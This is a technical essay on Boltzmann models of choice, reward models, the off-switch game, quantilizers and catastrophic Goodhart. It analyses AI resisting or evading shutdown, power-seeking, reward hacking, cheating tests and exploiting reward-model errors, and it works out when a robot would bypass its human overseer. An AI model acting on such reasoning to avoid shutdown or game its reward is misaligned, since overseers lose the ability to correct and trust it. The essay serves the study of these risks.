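Most of the accuracy comes from assuming that drivers want to arrive quickly. The last two rows differ in whether temperature applies to each road or to the whole path, just as a language model's temperature can apply to each token or to the whole answer. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first road. A Boltzmann rule that chooses one road at a time, valuing each by its best onward route, gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. A Boltzmann rule that chooses among whole paths gives each route a third.

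*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an observer who assumes the wrong β gets every reward wrong by the same factor, because choices depend only on the product of β and the scale of reward. This can matter if the observer has prior expectations about how large rewards are. In grid-world experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program with few demonstrations did best when it assumed the demonstrator was more random than they were. A lower β makes each choice weaker evidence, which keeps the program from inferring too much from a small sample.

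### Comparing answers in pairs

Developers of language models often ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt, and then train a reward model to give each answer a score $r$. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β set to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it from logistic noise with a scale of 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted win rates match the human ones (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). Developers then use the scores as rewards to train the language model.

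The model's predictions can be wrong. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 94% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences can instead be circular, because different qualities decide different comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

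People also differ in their preferences. A win rate of 80% could mean that everyone leans mildly towards A, or that 80% of people always choose A and 20% never do. The score gap is 1.39 in both cases, but in the second it measures the size of the majority, not how strongly anyone prefers A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot separate such groups and that rankings of three or more are needed.

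### Repeated mistakes

The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as independent, but people tend to repeat the same ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. An observer who knows the commuter wants a short walk and uses the Boltzmann rule will still predict B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest applying the rule to whole policies. The commuter picks a policy with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected return) and keeps it, so each day's choice helps to predict the next.

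The test used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model had seen only the current game, which lasted less than three minutes, but it did nearly as well as a model trained on many other recordings of human play.

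Laidlaw and Dragan knew the players' goal in advance and left inferring goals to later work, but repeated mistakes matter there too. Suppose either A or B is better by one unit, and an observer doesn't know which. At β = 1, each independent choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by 2.7, so four choices multiply them by 55. If the commuter chose a route once and then stuck to it, all four days multiply the odds by only 2.7, and an observer who ignores habit will become far too confident.

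### When irrationality helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied biases in simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They gave each person one bias by altering the Bellman equation. For example, some planned only a few steps ahead, and others overrated their chances of good outcomes. In 20 small random worlds, an observer then used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 reward functions a person had.

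An observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice could end up further from the truth than one who ignored the behaviour altogether. Suppose a small reward is close by and a large one is more than four steps away. Someone who plans only four steps ahead takes the small reward because they never consider the large one. The observer concludes that the large reward can't be worth much more than the small one.

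However, an observer who knew the person's bias could learn more about their goals than by watching a perfectly rational person. This was true of all but one type of bias, provided the bias had the right strength. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them reduced the observer's uncertainty from 1.38 nats to 0.69, which is roughly the difference between four equally likely reward functions and two.

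Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to infer goals better than assuming Boltzmann choice did. Real people have many biases, some undiscovered, so they are much harder to model than these simulated agents.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like. If a learner's average loss per choice shrinks to zero, an observer can identify good actions by copying the learner's latest choice. But the researchers prove that no method can guarantee to recover the sizes of the rewards in this case. If the learner instead settles into Boltzmann choice with a known β, the observer can choose a zero point for the scale and recover the sizes from how often the learner takes each action. For example, choosing tea eight times out of ten reveals how strongly the learner prefers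 it, which the observer couldn't tell if the learner chose tea every time.

### Liking tea or failing to get coffee

All these methods assume something about the mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we cannot infer that assumption from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who drinks tea may want tea and choose well, or want coffee and always choose the opposite. Both explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so more observation cannot show which is right.

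The Boltzmann rule has the same ambiguity, because changing the sign of both β and every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged: the two minus signs cancel. An observer who infers that people like what they choose most often assumes that β is positive.

Scientists often settle such questions by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and find that preferring shorter programs does not help. Reversing both the rewards and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. Another short explanation is that the person plans perfectly and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they actually do.

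They also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is probably longer than these, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Even without this claim, the reversed explanation is a problem, because a machine that adopted it would try to give people the opposite of what they want.

People judge one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Asking people what they want raises the same problem, since an answer is also behaviour, and a machine needs some assumption about how answers relate to goals.

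*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison in a reward model its own β. A language model estimates how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The more likely this is, the closer β is to zero and the less the comparison counts. Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions, each with a biased and an unbiased answer, using generated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four.

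| Model | Chooses the unbiased answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed β | about 1.7% |
| Trained with a β for each comparison | 67.6% |

Fixing β at each of four values did not help. The formula predicts this, because if most labels favour the biased answer, that answer gets the higher score at any positive β. Training then pushes the model to give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time, even if the labels favour it by only three to one.

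The method's success depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. The gain over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores wherever it had the direction wrong. The information that separates bias from preference therefore comes from outside the comparisons, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires.

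Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a machine overrule what people say they prefer. Overruling is easy to defend when a question has a right answer, as many of the researchers' questions do, but harder when someone takes a small reward now over a larger one later, because that choice could be a bias or simply what they want.

### An off switch and a noisy human

Assumptions about how randomly people choose also affect whether a machine should let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. The human then either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off, an outcome worth 0.

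Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +2 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 on average. A human who never makes mistakes would stop the plan only when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad.

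A noisy human approves a plan of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$. (The paper uses β for the temperature itself, so its perfect human has β = 0.) At β = 1, the human approves the good plan 88% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time:

$$0.6 \times 0.88 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 0.27 \times 1 \approx 0.95$$

| β of the human | Approves the good plan | Approves the bad plan | Value of waiting | Robot's best option |
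|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 100% | 0% | 1.20 | Wait |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 0.95 | Wait |
| 0.64 | 78% | 35% | 0.80 | Either |
| 0.2 | 60% | 45% | 0.54 | Act at once |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | Act at once |

The robot's decision depends on the β it assumes, which may be wrong. If the human's β is really 1 but the robot believes it is 0.2, the robot bypasses the human, whose judgement would have improved the result. A bad plan then goes ahead 40% of the time instead of 11%. If the robot makes the opposite mistake, it waits for a human whose β is only 0.2 and gets an expected payoff of 0.54 instead of 0.8, but the human can still stop it.

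The robot's own uncertainty matters as well. If it were sure that the plan was worth exactly 0.8, it would act at once however reliable the human was, short of perfection, because any press of the switch would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

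$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\text{slope}] - |\mu|\,P(\text{overruled})$$

The slope is how quickly the human's probability of approval rises with the plan's true value, and the last term is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If approval doesn't depend on the plan's value, the slope is zero and waiting has no advantage. A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In the simulations, adding too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

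The stakes also affect whether the robot should wait for the human. If the plan is worth +20 or −10, a human with a β of 0.2 judges it as accurately as a human with a β of 2 would judge the original plan. Waiting is then worth 11.3, against 8 for acting at once. The robot therefore consults this person about large decisions and acts without them on small ones. This makes sense only if people judge more accurately when more is at stake. But an important plan can also be hard to understand, and a single β does not allow for that.

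A robot could try to estimate β from a person's earlier choices. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models people who differ in both their tastes and their degree of rationality, and the human first sends the robot a set of choices. But someone who chooses consistently between tea and coffee may still judge a robot's plan poorly. Similarly, no single temperature fits one person's play across different games.

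People can also seem random because they lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a human and an AI assistant want the same thing but may each see something different. According to a summary in *The Oversight Game* (2025), this private information can lead even an AI with the right goal to resist shutdown. Suppose a human reasons perfectly but can't see what makes a plan good or bad. Their approval will have little to do with the plan's true value, so a robot that models them only with β will conclude that their judgement is poor. It may then act alone instead of showing them what it knows.

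## Whether softened choice makes a flawed objective safer

The robot in the off-switch game allows for being wrong about what its human wants. Many other agents optimise a fixed *proxy utility* without allowing for the ways it may differ from what their designers wanted. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a program trained to play a racing video game that earned a high score without completing the course. Some AI researchers blame such failures partly on argmax, which raises the question of whether a Boltzmann rule would be safer.

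### How a search finds the errors in a proxy

Turner and Baker (2022) argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest-rated one will find plans that fool the rating. They imagine a child who wants only to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first he works hard. As he gets to know her, he learns that she rates plans higher when they bring him near the gym teacher she has a crush on. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that scribbling certain runes on a blackboard makes his model of her return "10 million" instead of the usual 8 or 9.

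The mechanism is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top-rated option to be overrated. Suppose every plan is equally good, and each rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated of 10 plans is overrated by 1.5 on average, the top-rated of 1,000 by 3.2, and the top-rated of a million by 4.9. Longer plans make the problem worse because there are more of them. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a few may be overrated by far more than ordinary noise would produce.

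Turner and Baker would rather build an agent that wants the intended outcome itself, like the second child in their story, who wants to work hard and so has no reason to look for runes. In the comments, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that an AI that does not at least approximate argmax will lose a fair competition with one that does. Turner replied that argmax wastes effort because the agent has to protect its evaluations against the very plans it is searching for, and that a sensible agent would close off large parts of the search. Wei Dai answered that the agent would still be maximising over the remaining plans, and that people fall for scams and cults even though they consider few plans.

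An agent that considers three plans selects for errors in its objective much less strongly than one that considers a million. But if it leaves out plans only to save time, it has no particular reason to leave out the deceptive ones.

### Does softmax change the argument?

Another commenter told Wei Dai that useful AI will not be built on argmax. The commenter argued that predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that maximising over them mostly selects noise, and that handling this uncertainty correctly leads to something like softmax. Wei Dai asked which of the usual safety arguments would then fail. Suppose a superintelligent AI with a flawed utility function receives an order to shut down but expects far more utility from staying on. Softmax then gives staying on a probability close to 1.

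With a gap of 50 units at $T = 1$, the chance that the AI obeys is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{50}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22}$$

A designer would need a temperature of about 11 to raise that chance to even 1%. The AI would then choose almost at random between options that differed by only a unit or two, and most of its useful work consists of such choices.

The commenter replied that this example assumes the designers have already failed. The original argument was that maximising turns even a slight flaw in the utility function into a disaster as the agent plans further ahead. The commenter argued that uncertainty grows with every step, so small flaws instead matter less and less, and plans converge on *empowerment* whatever the utility function. Wei Dai still saw no reason why the original argument should fail with softmax in place of argmax, and the exchange ended there.

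Softmax helps against ordinary noise. In the example with a million equally good plans, softmax at $T = 1$ picks a plan that is overrated by 1.0 on average, and adding more plans hardly changes that average. Argmax picks one that is overrated by 4.9 on average. But if one plan is overrated by 50, its softmax weight is about 3 × 10¹⁵ times the combined weight of the other million, so the agent chooses it almost as reliably as argmax would.

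Better estimates also correct for noise under either rule. Suppose plans are typically worth 5, with a standard deviation of 2. An agent estimates plan A at 10 with a typical error of 1, and plan B at 14 with a typical error of 3. Bayes' rule moves both estimates towards 5, the noisier one further, giving 9.0 for A and 7.8 for B. Argmax with these corrected estimates picks A, while a Boltzmann rule with the original estimates picks B 98% of the time at $T = 1$. Turner and Baker warn that this correction depends on the agent's assumptions about typical values and errors, and that a wide enough search will find any large flaw in those assumptions too.

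The claim about planning uncertainty is partly right. If the expected utility difference between two plans shrinks by a tenth with each year of delay, a difference of 50 falls to about 2 after thirty years. An agent at $T = 1$ would then choose the lower-rated plan 11% of the time. But this shrinking comes from the agent's beliefs, so an argmax agent's utility gaps shrink just as much. It also shrinks differences that people care about, not only errors in the proxy, and it doesn't reduce errors whose effects are immediate.

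Empowerment is a poor answer to the shutdown example in particular. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes loosely defines empowerment as having lots of options in the future, and discusses an essay in which the AI writer Jacob Cannell makes it central to human motives and to AI. Byrnes notes that someone deliberately seeking empowerment would stay alive, win allies and accumulate money. If plans converge on empowerment regardless of the utility function, small flaws in that function may matter less. But an AI that has been switched off has no options, so almost every utility function would then give the AI a reason to stay on.

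### Sampling a plan or searching for one

Charles Foster, another participant in the discussion, thought both sides were overlooking a difference between searching for a high score and sampling from a model of sensible plans. A commenter gave the example of asking the language model GPT-3 for a 600-token essay praising a company. The commenter expected sampling to usually produce a reasonable essay, but said a search for the highest-scoring text might produce the word "good" 600 times.

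Someone else answered that sampling from a default distribution reweighted by an exponential of utility is itself a kind of maximising, because it maximises decision free energy. The usual worries about argmax should therefore apply to sampling too if the range of utilities is very wide. Foster accepted the mathematics, at least roughly, but pointed out that the maximising is over whole distributions, so each sampled plan is not necessarily the winner of a search.

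The protection that sampling gives the agent depends on how strongly the utilities reweight the default distribution. A deceptive plan that is rare under the default stays rare if the reweighting is mild. Exponential reweighting has no upper limit, so a high enough utility can make even a rare plan likely.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with a fixed limit on the reweighting. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea. A *quantilizer* starts from a default policy $\pi_0$ that its designers trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by proxy utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the default's probability, and samples from what is left:

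$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An action on the boundary keeps only part of its probability. Suppose actions A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 5, the default picks each equally often, and $q = 1/2$. The top half of the default's probability consists of all of A's third and half of B's, so the quantilizer picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. It would do the same if A were worth a million, because it uses only the ranking.

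Dividing by $q$ can raise an action's probability at most 1/$q$-fold. If each action has some hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the default, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the designers don't know what the harms are.

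Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected proxy utility. This is because, when no action's probability may exceed 1/$q$ times its default value, an agent maximizes expected proxy utility by raising the top-ranked action to that limit, then the next one, until the probabilities sum to 1.

The Boltzmann rule has no such limit. Suppose a harmful plan has a default probability of one in a million, and the proxy overrates it, placing it above all other plans, which all receive the same score.

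| Units by which the proxy overrates the plan | Boltzmann rule with the same default, β = 1 | Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007% | at most 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.015% | at most 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.2% | at most 0.01% |
| 15 | 77% | at most 0.01% |
| 20 | 99.8% | at most 0.01% |

For small errors, the Boltzmann rule is safer than the quantilizer because its choice probabilities depend on the size of the difference and the quantilizer's do not. Once the overrating passes ln(10⁶), or about 13.8, the Boltzmann agent chooses the harmful plan more often than not.

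A cap on KL divergence does not solve this. The quantilizer in the table diverges from its default by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent limited only by a 4.6-nat cap could raise the harmful plan's probability to 38%. KL divergence is an average over actions, so the agent can make one action vastly more likely provided that it leaves the others in their original proportions. The quantilizer limits the increase for each action separately.

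An agent can easily approximate a quantilizer by drawing $n$ plans from the default and carrying out the one with the highest rating. A harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among the draws, so its probability rises at most $n$-fold. With normally distributed ratings, the best of 100 draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ averages 2.67, so the approximation lowers the average rating only slightly.

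*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose that out of 1,000 states, ten falsely show the maximum reward of 1 and 190 others correctly show rewards between 0.9 and 0.99. An argmax agent always settles in a false state, while an agent with a threshold of 0.9 does so only 5% of the time. The expected loss is small when false states are rare, but setting the threshold above 0.99 gives the argmax result again.

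### What the bound needs

The guarantee is weak if the default itself does a lot of harm on average. If a thousandth of the default's actions each do 1,000 units of hidden harm, the default causes an average of one unit of harm per choice, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may cause 100. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives a reason to expect low average harm when the default imitates the people who wrote the proxy. They may forget to penalize some failures, but they should remember to penalize mistakes they often make themselves. Carey adds that good performance can't be guaranteed without some such assumption.

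That reason is weaker for mistakes people make without noticing. It fails entirely if the default gives every possible plan equal probability, since nobody has checked that most of those plans are harmless.

Taylor's quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated decisions. Suppose a harmful scheme takes ten steps, and a person would take each step with a probability of 10%, independently. The person would complete the scheme once in ten billion attempts on average. An agent with $q = 0.1$ that quantilizes each step separately may take every step with certainty. If it samples a whole ten-step plan instead, the limit applies to the whole scheme, and the chance of completing it is at most one in a billion. But the agent then has to commit to a plan before it sees how the early steps turn out, or sample complete policies, which are much harder to generate and rank.

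Usefulness is limited in the same way. An agent with $q = 0.001$ acts about as well as the best of a thousand plans sampled from its default. That may be enough to write a better letter than most people would, but not to produce a design that a person would come up with once in a trillion attempts. One commenter on Turner and Baker's essay therefore described quantilization as a "safety-capabilities tradeoff dial" that does not solve the safety problem.

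Still, a quantilizer avoids an old objection to agents that settle for a good enough result. Such an agent might build a maximiser to do its job, since a maximiser will surely pass the threshold. As MIRI explains, a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building a maximiser would be bizarre under the default. This protection may be weakening, because it is now ordinary for people to hand tasks to capable AI systems.

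### How much of the gain is real

So far the harmful plan has been a single outlier, but the overall effect of optimising a proxy depends on how common large errors are compared with large real gains. The proxy utility is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an action and $X$ is the error.

If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in $U$ is, on average, a gain in $V$. For example, if both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ gets an average proxy utility of 3.8, of which 1.9 is true value and 1.9 is error. If the error had nine times the variance of the value, a tenth of the gain would be true value.

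The Boltzmann rule also gives an even division between value and error here, for a reason that is easy to see in the exponent:

$$e^{\beta U} = e^{\beta V}\,e^{\beta X}$$

When value and error are independent, the agent gets exactly as much true value as it would from a perfect proxy at the same β, because the weight on error does not change how the rule treats value. However, half of the agent's KL divergence is wasted on selecting for error. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result: if value and error are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as the penalty on KL divergence shrinks. In this case, a flawed proxy is less efficient than a perfect one but not dangerous.

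The outcome is different when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for city sizes and financial losses. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then reach arbitrarily high proxy utility while staying arbitrarily close to the default. If the true value does not have a heavy tail, it ends up no higher under these policies than under the default. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

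A policy can raise average proxy utility through errors alone by choosing hugely overrated actions very rarely. To gain at least 10 points, it can take actions overrated by at least 100 points a tenth of the time, or actions overrated by at least a million points once in 100,000 times. The table compares the information each option requires when the default chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, a heavy tail, and when it is $e^{-x}$.

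| Size of the errors used | How often the policy uses them | Cost with a heavy tail (nats) | Cost with an exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, larger errors are rarer, but the policy also has to select them less often, and this second effect is stronger. The KL divergence therefore falls towards zero, and no KL penalty, however strict, removes the strategy's advantage. With the exponential tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats.

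The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which could allow real improvement. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold KL divergence at a target. An AI can then raise its reward in three ways: giving better answers, exploiting errors more often, or exploiting larger errors. Once the errors are large, worse answers reduce its reward only slightly and leave more of the allowed divergence for exploiting still larger errors.

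### Too much selection

Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among actions whose proxy utility exceeds a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer described by its cutoff instead of by $q$. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value returns to the default's average as the threshold rises. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution does, and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

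To see the decline in a simple case, suppose the true values of actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for 999 actions in 1,000 but overrates the other by between 100 and 1,000,000 points, regardless of its true value.

| Fraction $q$ | Share of choices that are overrated actions | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (default) | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
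| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% or less | 100% | about 0 |

Moderate selection works well because good actions are more common than overrated ones. Below about $q = 0.8\%$, further selection mostly removes good actions. Average proxy utility keeps rising throughout the table, so a designer who watched only the proxy would not notice the decline in true utility. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which language models' performance on the true objective also began to fall when training moved them too far from their starting point.

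The 1/$q$ bound holds in every row, and the overrated actions are ordinary rather than harmful. A quantilizer can therefore keep its safety guarantee and still be no more useful than its default.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a small one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The small model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the chat model's texts. An outlier made the shape of Starling's distribution on random tokens ambiguous.

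Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also used an automated search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts, but it was extremely improbable under the chat model, with a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search therefore found no errors like those the theorem requires, which are enormous and can be exploited with little divergence from the chat model.

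This is reassuring about those two models but is limited evidence about errors. Reward is the sum of value and error, and a light tail in the sum suggests a light tail in the error without proving it. The reassuring theorems also assume that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. For instance, a reward model that prefers long answers may overrate answers that pad out a good point. An agent that acts in the world can also reach more extreme outcomes than a single piece of text can. For example, an agent rewarded for an account's balance may find a single software fault that adds a billion dollars.

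Capping the reward prevents this kind of runaway error, as Kwa and colleagues point out, but it does not prevent cheating. Suppose a program gives an answer 1 point if its code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The starting model writes a real solution 1% of the time and cheats its way past the tests 0.01% of the time. Because both kinds of answer score 1 point, a Boltzmann rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and cheats make up about 1% of the passing answers at every temperature. On a harder problem, where the model finds a real solution only once in a million attempts but cheats as often as before, cheats make up 99% of the passing answers, again at every temperature. Changing that share would require a better test or a different starting model.

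Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has. Something about the errors, or about how training proceeds, must also have helped.

### Rare disasters come round again

A Boltzmann rule never rules out an action that its default allows. An agent with a chance of 10⁻⁴ per step of doing something disastrous has a 63% chance of doing it at least once in 10,000 steps:

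$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

An argmax agent that recognised a disaster as the worse option would never choose it. Softening the choice adds a risk, even with a perfect utility function, because the agent could then choose the disaster despite ranking it lower.

Lowering the temperature makes the agent less likely to choose a disaster that the proxy rates as bad, but more likely to choose one that the proxy overrates. If a disaster is rated 9.2 units worse than the safe action, its probability per step is about 10⁻⁴ at $T = 1$ and 10⁻⁸ at $T = 0.5$. Over 10,000 steps, the risk falls from 63% to 0.01%. The same change raises the probability of the harmful plan, which has a default probability of one in a million and is overrated by 10 units, from 2.2% to 99.8%. No single temperature protects against both kinds of disaster, and a designer who knew which was the greater danger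 would already know a good deal about what was wrong with the proxy.

Quantilizers do better on disasters that the proxy scores low, giving them zero probability if enough of the default's actions rank higher. The risk from other disasters still accumulates. If the default has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one at each step, the risk over 10,000 steps is 1%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may raise the chance per step to 10⁻⁴, which makes the total risk 63%. To keep total risk fixed over longer jobs, designers therefore have to use a larger $q$, which makes the agent weaker.

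Designers can also give an action zero probability in the default, or add a separate check between the agent's choice and its execution. Both work for disasters that someone can describe in advance. Fowler's cap on entropy production is one attempt to cover disasters that no one has described, using a single measurement.

Repetition also makes noise less likely to hold back an agent with bad goals. If randomness makes such an agent pass up half of its opportunities to disable its off switch, the probability that it has disabled the switch after ten opportunities is 99.9%. When an action cannot be undone, randomness only delays it unless the chance per step is tiny. Repetition can also help the operators. If the agent obeys a shutdown order 0.7% of the time, which is its chance with a gap of 5 units at $T = 1$, at least one of a thousand separate orders would almost certainly succeed. With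 a gap of 50, the operators would need about 5 × 10²¹ orders.

### Noisy agents and power

For many goals, an agent does better if it stays switched on and keeps its options open. Earlier theorems established this tendency for agents that choose optimally, but left open whether noisier agents share it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency depends on the decision procedure being *retargetable*, not on its choosing optimally. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

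One of their examples is a procedure that involves no rationality. It takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses outcome A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. More generally, if one set of outcomes is larger than another, most settings of a retargetable procedure lead to the larger set. An agent has many more possible outcomes if it stays on than if it is dead or switched off, so most settings lead it to stay on. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the results as covering a range of decision-makers, from optimal to random.

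Suppose an agent that follows the Boltzmann rule can either switch itself off or stay on and choose one of two outcomes. It chooses among all three options at once, and its goal assigns them utilities of 10, 9 and 5 in some order.

| $T$ | Switches off if that is the best outcome | If it is second | If it is the worst | Average over all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
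| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 5 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 33% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Averaged over the six possible goals, the agent stays on two thirds of the time at any temperature. Each outcome has each utility equally often across the goals, so each outcome gets a third of the choices, and two of the three outcomes involve staying on. Temperature changes only how much the chance of staying on varies between goals. At $T = 1$, an agent that likes being off best usually switches off. At $T = 5$, the agent stays on more than half the time under all six goals.

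The effect is stronger with more options. In the earlier example of one action worth 10 and a thousand worth 5, suppose the action worth 10 is switching off. An argmax agent switches off, but a Boltzmann agent at $T = 1$ stays on 87% of the time, so noise can keep an agent running even when its own utility function favors switching off.

How much this matters for real systems depends on how they get their goals. The theorem counts all settings equally, but developers do not pick goals at random, and they can train systems specifically to be willing to stop. According to Turner's thesis, if training procedures are highly retargetable, they may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. The number of outcomes also depends on how a modeller divides them up, as with the buses in the earlier example.

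A default policy offers a more practical reply, because it need not change when the goal does. Turner and Tadepalli mention that a procedure that always chooses A, whatever its settings, is not retargetable. A trusted default can similarly limit how much an agent's behaviour changes with its goal. Suppose the default refuses a shutdown order once in 1,000 times. A quantilizer with this default and $q = 0.01$ refuses at most one order in ten, whatever its goal. A Boltzmann agent with the same default, β = 1 and a gap of 50 units in favour of staying on refuses practically every time.
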